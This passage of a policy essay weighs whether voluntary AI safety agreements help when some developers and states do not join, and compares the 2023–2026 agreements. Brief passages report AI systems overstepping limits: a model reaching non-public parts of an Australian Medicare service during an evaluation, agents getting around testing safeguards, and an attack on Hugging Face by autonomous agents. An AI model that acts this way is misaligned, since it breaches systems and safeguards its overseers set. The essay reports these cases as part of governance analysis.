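# Whether AI safety agreements reduce risk when some developers and states stay out

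## Which AI safety agreements exist and who has stayed out

In an AI safety agreement, companies, governments or both publicly state how they will test and control the most capable AI systems and warn one another when something goes wrong. Most of these agreements concern frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The agreements address the risks that a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, or that it will escape human control. Seven American companies made safety promises at the White House in July 2023, and at least eight other significant agreements have followed.

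Nearly all AI safety agreements are voluntary commitments, which are published promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. None covers every company and state able to build the most advanced systems. An agreement has partial participation when some of the actors able to cause the harm it is meant to prevent have not joined. Actors that have joined are signatories, and actors that could cause the harm but have not joined are outsiders. A country with almost no AI industry is therefore not an outsider, even if it has not joined.

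Three agreements from the autumn of 2026 illustrate the problem of partial participation. On 21 September, a group of national leaders launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Neither the United States nor China was among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 9 November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting convened by President Macron of France. A day later, Google, Meta, the United States and China had still not signed it, according to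 Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

Each agreement is missing some developers or states, and the missing parties differ between agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in both the Accord and the Paris Call, and no Chinese developer is in either. It is unclear how much a careful company's promise reduces risk, or whether it might even increase it, while a less careful rival, or a rival state, remains free to do what the company has given up.

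### The agreements by date

The table gives signatories at launch unless a cell carries another date. Companies and states can join later, and several lists have grown.

| Agreement | What signatories promise | Who signed | Capable actors missing | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Test models before release, partly with outside experts; protect trained models from theft; share information about risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more companies in September 2023 | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | No penalty |
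| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Identify frontier risks together; cooperate on policy | 28 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, and the EU | None of the leading AI states; companies are not parties | Nothing |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot hold below its own thresholds | 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu | DeepSeek, Alibaba | No penalty |
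| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | General principles for open, inclusive, safe and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and international bodies, including France, China and India | United States, Britain | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Assess and reduce the gravest risks; report serious incidents; follow rules on transparency and copyright | As of August 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others; xAI for the safety chapter only | As of August 2025: Meta, Chinese developers | Signing is voluntary; fines come from the EU AI Act, which also covers companies that refused |
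| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Work towards common standards, shared incident reports and perhaps a UN-backed institution | 22 leaders from 20 countries | United States, China, Britain, France; companies are not parties | Nothing |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel, 25 September 2026 | Exchange views on risks and benefits; set up a channel for AI incidents | United States, China | All other states; companies are not parties | Nothing public |
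| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Mistral, Chinese developers | No penalty; "morally binding" |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, 9 November 2026 | Common evaluation framework; disclosure of known risks; shutdown mechanisms; incident sharing | Six or nine states and nine or ten companies, depending on the list | As of 10 November: United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI, Chinese developers | No penalty |

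In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are documents describing the risks a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. The promise can require a company not to build a model at all, but each company sets its own thresholds, and the written commitments don't show whether the companies kept them.

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control. It has the backing of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The 22 include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and the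 United Arab Emirates among the other countries. The leaders want developers to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds, and enable verification, in which someone other than the signatory checks that it keeps its promise.

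The word "mandatory" has no legal force in that text. Hindustan Times pointed out that the leaders created no agency, required no testing, and left the thresholds for governments to negotiate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek are all based outside the twenty countries. Even if all twenty turned the Call into law, those laws would mostly apply to these companies only when they sell in those countries.

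The Accord, by contrast, includes the companies but not other governments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Company staff monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release, with special attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are to make sure that models do not break into other people's systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

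That is a sensible chain of control, and its third layer is nominally verification, but the Accord sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. Two companies could both comply while one faces a far tougher examination than the other. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, which may narrow this difference, but the Accord doesn't require them to reach any particular standard by a set date.

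The Paris Call is longer and asks for more kinds of commitment. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text, in which signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise fail-safe mechanisms to shut models down during training and internal use as well as after release.

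The shutdown promise is probably the most concrete one in any of the three texts, but it covers only operations "within their control". A developer cannot shut down other people's copies of an open-weight model, because its trained parameters are published and anyone can run or alter them. In the Paris Call, developers "acknowledge" that people can strip the safeguards from a model and recognise the importance of dealing with that, but they promise no particular step. Developers will support outside testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could satisfy by carrying on as before.

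The Paris Call has no penalties. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told the press that the Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk.

### Who signed the Paris Call

Official sources disagree about who has joined the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil-society groups, including LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. The Government of the Netherlands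 published a later list on 10 November that adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states, and omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

The three extra states, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, may have signed within a day, or Dutch officials may have copied the attendance list. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, reported that the leaders of Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan, the United Kingdom, Bahrain and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting alongside France. Those nine countries match the Dutch list exactly, but the same report gives only six signing states. Until one of the three confirms a signature, six is the safer number for 9 November. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, so both lists may be out of date.

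The published texts of the declaration also differ on verification. The Dutch version and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the areas where participants agree that results are urgent. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but not verification. The omission matters because the declaration has no penalties, though the Canadian version may be an earlier draft that nobody replaced.

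The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are on neither list, so the disagreement barely affects the answer to who has stayed out. The number of names overstates the Paris Call's support among frontier developers. Of the ten companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic are plainly frontier developers, while Microsoft and Mistral are debatable. Synthesia makes video avatars, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face is best known for hosting other people's models.

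Staying out means different things in different cases. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign, which fits Trump's declared opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A missing signature is weak evidence that a company is careless. Meta did not sign in Paris, but it had signed the Accord, and on 22 November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligent systems.

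### The channel between Washington and Beijing

One agreement includes both leading AI powers. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two statements together, and they nearly match apart from the name. Both say the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. The next exchange is planned "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

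EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that no public document specified what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In a case from June 2026, by OpenAI's own account, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Nobody outside the two governments can tell whether Washington would have to alert Beijing to something like that. Australia, whose prime minister signed the Call for Control, is not a party to the channel.

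It is doubtful whether the November talks took place in the form the two governments had promised. On 17 November they had still not announced a date. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had spoken of working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA noted that the agreement Bessent described appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither account mentions a separate session of the Dialogue. There also appears to be no public record of a working exchange on incident alerts, which would make the channel usable.

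### Three distinctions

Arguments about these agreements often go wrong because people run together three properties that vary independently.

An agreement is legally binding if someone with authority can penalise a party for breaking it. The following three are voluntary, despite the strong language used in or about them. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", the Call for Control contains the word "mandatory", and signatories of the Paris Call promise "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities establish or recognise. Those signatories have nothing to comply with where a national authority has set no standard. The EU Code is a mixed case because a company can decline to sign it but still has the duties in the law behind it.

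Whether an agreement is partial or complete depends on how many of the capable actors have joined, and the total number of signatures is a poor measure of that. The 2025 Paris summit statement had about 60 signatories, but they did not include the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. The incident channel has only two members but covers more of the world's frontier AI than the Call for Control, which has twenty countries. Completeness also depends on the harm in question. Few companies can train a frontier model, but many people can download an open-weight one and remove its safeguards, so an agreement could include every frontier developer and still be partial for misuse of published models.

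An agreement is demanding to the extent that signatories must do something they would not have done anyway. The Seoul commitments were demanding on paper, because a company could in principle have to abandon a model. The Bletchley Declaration was not demanding, because its signatories, including both the United States and China, had to do little beyond talk and cooperate.

An agreement can be criticized for weak enforcement, weak requirements or missing participants, and fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call lacks enforcement would still apply if Google and Meta signed it, and China's absence would still be a problem if the agreement carried heavy fines. A law can also be binding but demand little, or be binding and strict in one jurisdiction while developers elsewhere ignore it.

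### What could go wrong, and four views of it

Free-riding means benefiting from safety measures that others pay for, without contributing. A developer that skips expensive tests still benefits if its rivals' tests prevent a disaster that would have ruined the whole industry.

Displacement, which climate economists call leakage, occurs when restraint among signatories causes outsiders to do more of the dangerous activity, for instance by taking on customers the signatories turned away. It is a stronger charge than free-riding, because a free-rider may just carry on as before.

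An agreement creates false security when it leads the public and legislators to believe a danger is handled, although the agreement does not handle it. This can happen even if no outsider changes its behaviour.

Crowding out happens when a voluntary commitment lowers the chance that legislators pass a binding law. It can occur without false security, because a legislator may know that a pledge is weak and still cite it as a reason to vote against a bill.

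Companies that sign AI safety agreements may already have been more careful than those that don't. Such a prior difference, called a selection effect, would make it hard to measure what the agreements do. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Paris Call, but comparing them with companies that signed neither would not by itself show what effect signing had.

Four positions on partial agreements run through the debate, and a person can hold more than one of them.

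- A partial agreement is better than none, because it makes some dangerous developers safer now and gives others something to join later.
- A partial agreement gives false assurance, because the public and legislators relax while the danger from outsiders, and often from signatories too, stays where it was.
- Restraint by some developers helps the less careful, because customers, talent and influence over the technology pass to whoever did not hold back.
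- Governments should bind those who stay out or make them pay for it, because voluntary promises leave the decision with the very actors whose conduct is the worry.

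## The case that a partial agreement is better than none

People who defend partial agreements rarely claim that one would be enough. Rishi Sunak and Yoon Suk-yeol, then the leaders of Britain and South Korea, hosted the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Just before the summit, they published a joint newspaper article titled "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom". In such a race, rivals keep cutting safety measures to match each other. They conceded that "significant gaps still remain" in global governance (The Japan Times, 2024).

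Most Chinese developers did not sign the commitments in Seoul, but Sunak said the commitments set "a precedent for global standards on AI safety", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. In the same article, Yoshua Bengio called them an important step forward, but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, makes the same case in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). He argues that voluntary commitments can create a "floor" for consensus on the measures needed against the worst risks, though they don't replace regulation. He calls them "temporary scaffolding" that American and Chinese companies could put up until governments establish something permanent.

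In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien say the White House commitments of 2023 may be an important step, but leave open whether these will be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". The research organisation GovAI published the piece as their own view.

Alexander Stubb and Jonas Gahr Støre defend their 2026 Call for Control in broader terms. Stubb said that people can compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation is the right choice, according to the President of Finland's office. When the broadcaster NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he granted the point, then said that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available. His reason was that a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med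 internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). This explains why Norway tried an appeal but isn't evidence that appeals work.

The case for a partial agreement depends on whether there is less danger with it than without it. An agreement could reduce danger despite large gaps and no penalties, or fail to do so even with many prominent signatories. Supporters rely on four mechanisms, each of which can work or fail separately.

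### Safer systems among the signatories

The most direct benefit is that signatories build and run their own systems more carefully. This helps even if outsiders do nothing, as long as part of the danger comes from the signatories.

Some of the risk clearly comes from developers that sign safety agreements. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders point to AI systems that recently got around testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". Enikos.gr's *AI* connects that passage with the cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous agents. Preventing another attack like that would be a real gain even if DeepSeek never signed an agreement. But OpenAI had already signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments when the attack happened, so signing clearly doesn't guarantee that a developer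 will prevent one.

This mechanism works only if signing leads a company to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release or abandoning a model to its own disadvantage. Comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign would help test this, but a fair comparison is hard to find because companies that choose to sign may already differ from those that don't.

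Looking for decisions that test results changed is more useful than counting tests. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the 2023 commitments included red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but did not explain how the results would affect the decision to release it. A company could find something alarming, release the model anyway and still have kept its word. The Seoul promise to hold back models that are too risky closed that gap on paper. A later section on compliance covers whether test results have changed companies' decisions.

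### Common tests and incident reports

A small group can also work out methods that a larger one will need. At a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their publicly backed AI safety institutes in a network. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) names the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Singapore among them. China is not listed, although its officials attended the summit. According to the UK government, the institutes were to share information about models' capabilities and risks and to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents".

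Companies had made a similar start a year earlier. Within a week of making their commitments at the White House, four of the seven signatories (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose aims included standardised safety evaluations. The other three, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, did not join at the launch. Ee and O'Brien thought that the White House's endorsement of information sharing might also ease researchers' concern that antitrust law could limit cooperation on safety between competitors.

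The case for starting with a small group is strongest where nobody yet knows the right method. Ten institutes can try a test, compare results and discard it more easily than a hundred governments can negotiate one. Free-riding also does little harm here, because an outsider who uses a published test without having paid for it makes everyone slightly safer. Incident reports spread less easily, because members may share them only with one another, and the group may never learn of an outsider's accidents.

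If two institutes tested the same model and reached comparable results, that would be evidence that this mechanism works, as would one developer fixing a flaw because another had reported it. Launching a network or a forum doesn't show that it works. The Call's signatories want governments to share reports of serious incidents, so they would need to show at least one report that led someone to act.

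### A promise that others can cite

Once a company has published a promise, employees, journalists and courts can hold the company to it. Critics can then say that the company broke its word, which is usually easier to establish than that it ought to behave better.

The press has already used one such promise to question the British government. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute that access. The following month, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry about the problem and when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The Bletchley promise allowed the press to ask a precise and embarrassing question, but asking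 it produced neither a direct answer nor access to the models.

The mechanism is confirmed only if a company changes its behaviour after someone confronts it with its promise, so a critical article is not enough. An employee might, for example, cite a published safety framework in an internal dispute and win a delay. In court, a claimant or regulator would have to persuade a judge that a company misled people by advertising a safeguard it did not use. The arguments for these agreements offer little evidence of either, so the claims about employees and courts are predictions for now.

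Journalists can hold a company to a promise much more easily if the promise includes a date and a named tester. Companies in Seoul promised to be open with the public about their safety measures, but they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company accused of secrecy can therefore answer that it weighed the benefit to society and found it too small.

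### A text that others can adopt

The last mechanism is that an agreement puts a standard into writing, which newcomers and legislators can later adopt instead of inventing their own.

Singer's main example is the set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. A think tank under China's industry ministry organised the commitments. Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the Chinese and Seoul texts, including promises to red-team models and to be open about their limits. He concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. If he is right, the Seoul text influenced companies that had not signed it.

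The Chinese companies adopted only part of the Seoul text. Their text has more detailed requirements on data security and a specific line on open-source models, but it lacks the focus on red lines, meaning the dangerous capabilities a model should not reach and what a company does if a model reaches them. Those parts of the Seoul text are the most likely to stop a dangerous model. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

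Singer also gives an example of a pledge that became law. In 2019 and 2020, working groups in a Chinese industry alliance drew up recommendations and a joint pledge, which he says became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This precedent may not apply in the United States because, as Singer points out, Chinese industry pledges have government backing from the beginning. They are therefore weak evidence of what Congress would do with a promise from OpenAI.

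To confirm that a partial agreement influences later signatories or laws, we would need to find a specific requirement from the agreement in a later signatory's commitments or a later law, and have some reason to think it would not have been included anyway. Growth in the number of signatories is weaker evidence. The British government had added more organisations to the list of Seoul signatories by February 2025, but that doesn't show whether they changed their practices.

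### Why start without everyone

Someone might accept all four mechanisms and still prefer to wait for an agreement that includes every capable actor. Supporters of partial agreements answer that waiting lets any one of those actors block an agreement.

Suppose an agreement takes effect only if all ten actors accept it, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten accept is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, since one government's choice may lead others to make the same one. Requiring unanimity also gives every actor a veto, which it can use to demand changes in return for its consent, and the least willing actor has the most to gain from doing so.

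In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI. If Stubb and Støre had needed his consent, they would have had no text to publish. Instead they moved quickly. Støre recalled that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, answered his message within ten minutes to say that Canada was in, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays a Wall Street Journal account.

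The two organisers have also tried to leave room for others to join. Stubb told Politico that he hoped for momentum that would bring in more players. He preferred a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject it merely for being under the UN, as Enikos.gr reported. Another reason not to wait is that there is little time to win over a government that rejects the whole idea. By 24 November the UN chief was urging nations to set up safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

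The veto argument shows that a small group can start sooner, but not that it can achieve much. Digi24's *SUA resping „controlul global” al inteligenței artificiale* reports that Christopher Painter, a former cybersecurity coordinator at the US State Department, said these efforts have limited effectiveness if the United States, home to many of the laboratories, does not take part. His view is compatible with the supporters' claim, because they need only show that a partial agreement has some positive effect and does no harm elsewhere.

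The signatories can also do more alone on some of their three requests than on others. They can coordinate standards and share incident reports with one another immediately. Pre-deployment testing mostly needs the cooperation of companies based in other countries. An international institution able to verify what happens inside an American or Chinese laboratory would need the consent of that laboratory's government, so the United States and China can still veto that request.

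The argument overlooks the option of enforcing existing law. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on as they are. He said the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. A partial agreement may well be better than waiting for a complete one and still be worse than enforcing these laws. Governments could do both, unless they use the agreement as an excuse not to enforce the laws they have.

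### Wide membership against demanding terms

The most serious difficulty for supporters comes from their own aim of an agreement that others will join, because an agreement broad enough to attract everyone may require little that its members do not already do.

The direct benefit of an agreement is roughly the number of signatories multiplied by how much each one changes its behaviour. Three companies that each accept one costly safeguard therefore produce more direct benefit than twenty that change nothing. More demanding terms change each signatory's behaviour more but tend to drive signatories away, so the best agreement lies somewhere between one that everyone can sign and one that only the most careful developer would accept.

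For example, all seven companies signed the White House commitments, but they promised almost nothing about when to publish model weights, the trained parameters. The companies disagreed on this question. Meta had published some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were reluctant to do so. At least one company would probably have refused to sign a rule for or against publication. The signatories instead promised to release weights "only when intended", and Ee and O'Brien noted that the announcement gave no details on how a company should decide.

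Weak terms don't always attract the missing actors, because a government that dislikes the whole project may still stay out. The statement at the 2025 Paris summit contained only general principles, and the United States and Britain still refused to sign it. The American delegation objected to its references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*.

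Supporters reply that a weak text can be tightened later. They can point to Bletchley, where governments promised little more than to cooperate, and to Seoul six months later, where companies accepted limits on what they would build. Singer's floor and Sunak's precedent, if they worked, would lead to this kind of tightening.

But tightening an agreement usually requires the consent of its members, and some of them may have signed only because it was weak. That gives them the same veto that supporters wanted to escape. The move from Bletchley to Seoul avoided this problem because a smaller group of companies signed a new text, so the 28 governments did not have to amend their declaration. The drawback was narrower Chinese participation. China's government had signed at Bletchley, but only one Chinese frontier developer, Zhipu, signed the stricter commitments at the Seoul summit, even though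 their creators had approached other Chinese companies.

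## The case that a partial agreement gives false assurance

Some critics think an agreement can do harm even if it changes nothing inside the companies that sign it, because people who believe they are protected stop asking for protection. A month after the White House commitments of July 2023, an opinion article in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, warned that voluntary commitments tend to offer "false assurance, creating an illusion of safety and security".

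This is a more serious charge than weakness. If everyone can see that an agreement is weak, it is merely useless and deceives nobody.

### What the critics say

The White House Accord of September 2026 drew some of the harshest criticism. Gary Marcus, an American psychologist and longtime critic of generative AI, said the companies were really announcing that they had agreed not to be regulated and not to give the public a voice, and then adding "Trust us". The science magazine Nautilus collected his remarks with those of Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, and Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance. Weatherall found the Accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety for themselves and face no stated consequences for a breach. Jarovsky pointed out that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to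 measure them. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

CeSIA had called for firm prohibitions a year before it complained that the Paris Call was too weak. In September 2025 it helped coordinate the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. The proposals included bans on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that can copy themselves without human approval. The signatories welcomed companies' voluntary commitments but thought them insufficient for real enforcement, according to InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια* (2025). CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, said that nations "must at least agree on what AI must never do", as quoted in HOLO's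 *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). The Paris Call sets no such limits, so more signatures would not have met his demand.

The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, criticised the Seoul commitments on similar grounds in 2024. Its *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* accepts that safety frameworks are useful as one layer of defence, but objects that companies can break them "without serious repercussions" and that the pursuit of profit can weaken safety practices even where intentions are good. The group wanted binding law, and thought campaigners should stop spending most of their political energy on voluntary frameworks.

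These criticisms don't imply that the agreements misled anyone. Two critics of the 2023 commitments came closer to alleging false assurance. Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* quotes Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, as saying of the White House that "they want to look like they're doing something". The Atlantic's *AI Companies Are Trying to Have It Both Ways* (2023) quotes Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, as saying that companies could "ease regulatory pressure by pretending this fixes the problem".

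### Three separate claims

The argument that a partial agreement gives false assurance combines three claims, one about the public, one about legislators and one about who sets the standard. Any one could be true even if the other two are false.

**The public infers protection that does not exist.** People involved in the Accord encouraged this. Trump told reporters that "it really is a form of protection" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the Accord "should give people more confidence" that the technology will work as intended. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes his post, opens by describing the White House as "protecting Americans from artificial intelligence going rogue".

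Politicians, executives and a partisan outlet offered reassurance in these statements, but the statements aren't evidence that anyone accepted it. Showing that would require comparing what people believed with and without the pledge.

**Legislators treat the pledge as a reason not to act.** Eastland reported that the Accord "seeks to sidestep new government rules". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done, whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start". House Speaker Mike Johnson had called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress were introducing bills to mandate safeguards.

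But Trump and Johnson would probably have resisted a law even without the Accord. In 2023, Bender guessed that the White House had turned to voluntary commitments because a divided Congress left it few other options. If she was right, the absence of a law led to the pledge, which may not have made a law any less likely. The Accord didn't reassure Warren either. The claim about legislators therefore depends on whether undecided ones would have voted for a bill if the companies had promised nothing.

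Legislators can also build on a pledge. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the Accord's independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*.

Even a pledge that discourages legislation may be worth having. Suppose the pledge removes one point of risk by itself and a binding law would remove another five. The pledge does net harm only if it lowers the chance of the law by more than 20 percentage points, since a fifth of five points is one point. A pledge that removes no risk does harm if it lowers that chance even slightly.

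**Companies write the standards they are later judged by.** Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at Berkeley, said in 2023 that companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded". Bender thought the commitments might be vague because the companies would accept nothing more precise. The Accord has the same weakness, because the companies will meet to work out the standards it leaves open.

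This is the easiest of the three claims to establish because it depends mostly on an agreement's text and who drafts the standards under it. It could be true even if the public and legislators were thoroughly sceptical. It also makes the other two claims more plausible, because a company could truthfully announce that it had met an easy standard. The Press Herald writer expected companies to interpret the same commitment differently, and to read it loosely when a strict reading would cost them money.

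Companies know their own systems best, so a good standard would probably need their help. But Cahn objected to leaving them in charge, which governments don't do with carmakers or nuclear power plants. Sacks argued that existing law would punish a company that neglected security, but safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

### The argument from cheap signatures

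Critics rarely set out their reasoning step by step, but the argument can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Signing is cheap, both for a company that intends to keep its promise and for one that doesn't.
2. Observers can't tell the sincere signatories from the insincere ones.
3. A signature therefore carries little information about how a company will behave.
4. Observers nevertheless act as if it carried a lot.
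5. They therefore take fewer precautions than the danger calls for.

There is good evidence that developers can sign safety agreements without changing much of what they do. In 2023, The Atlantic noted that the companies were already taking many of the steps they promised at the White House. Eastland pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had also committed to independent evaluators before they signed the Accord.

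A promise may be harder for a company to break than to make, because staff, regulators and courts can hold the company to it. A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries raised this objection in a comment on the Center for AI Safety's article, adding that a publicly traded company may be liable for misleading its shareholders.

The first premise therefore has to cover the expected penalty for getting caught breaking a promise as well as the burden of signing it. Jarovsky's complaint about undefined terms matters here because vague terms make a promise easy to sign and violations hard to prove. It is hard to show that a company lacks "robust internal controls" when nobody has defined them.

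When a pledge is easy to sign, a signature is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose that half of 200 developers are careful and half are careless, and that 95 of the careful ones and 90 of the careless ones sign. About 51 per cent of the signatories are then careful, compared with 50 per cent of all developers, so learning that a company has signed should barely change an observer's mind about it.

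Suppose half of all developers are careful, and the pledge is so demanding that only 20 per cent of careless developers will sign it, while 80 per cent of careful ones still will. Then 80 per cent of the signatories are careful, so a signature is useful evidence that a developer is careful.

The weak pledge gives false assurance when an observer treats it like the demanding one and becomes 80 per cent confident when the evidence supports only 51. An observer who stays at 51 per cent hasn't been misled, though the pledge is the same. The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, that observers don't discount the weak pledge. If they do, the argument fails, even if the critics are right about the text.

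The critics' evidence mostly supports the first three premises. Weatherall, Jarovsky and the Center for AI Safety explain why a signature should not count for much, but the fourth premise is about how voters and legislators respond to one.

A developer can also sign an agreement that requires little change and still do real safety work. If OpenAI already uses independent evaluators, a reader of the Accord would correctly conclude that outsiders examine OpenAI's models. But the Accord doesn't give those evaluators the power to stop a release, so the reader would be wrong to infer that they can.

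### Why missing members make it worse

Partial participation can also lead people to misjudge the danger. A reader who understands that a pledge is voluntary may still overestimate how many of the capable developers have made it.

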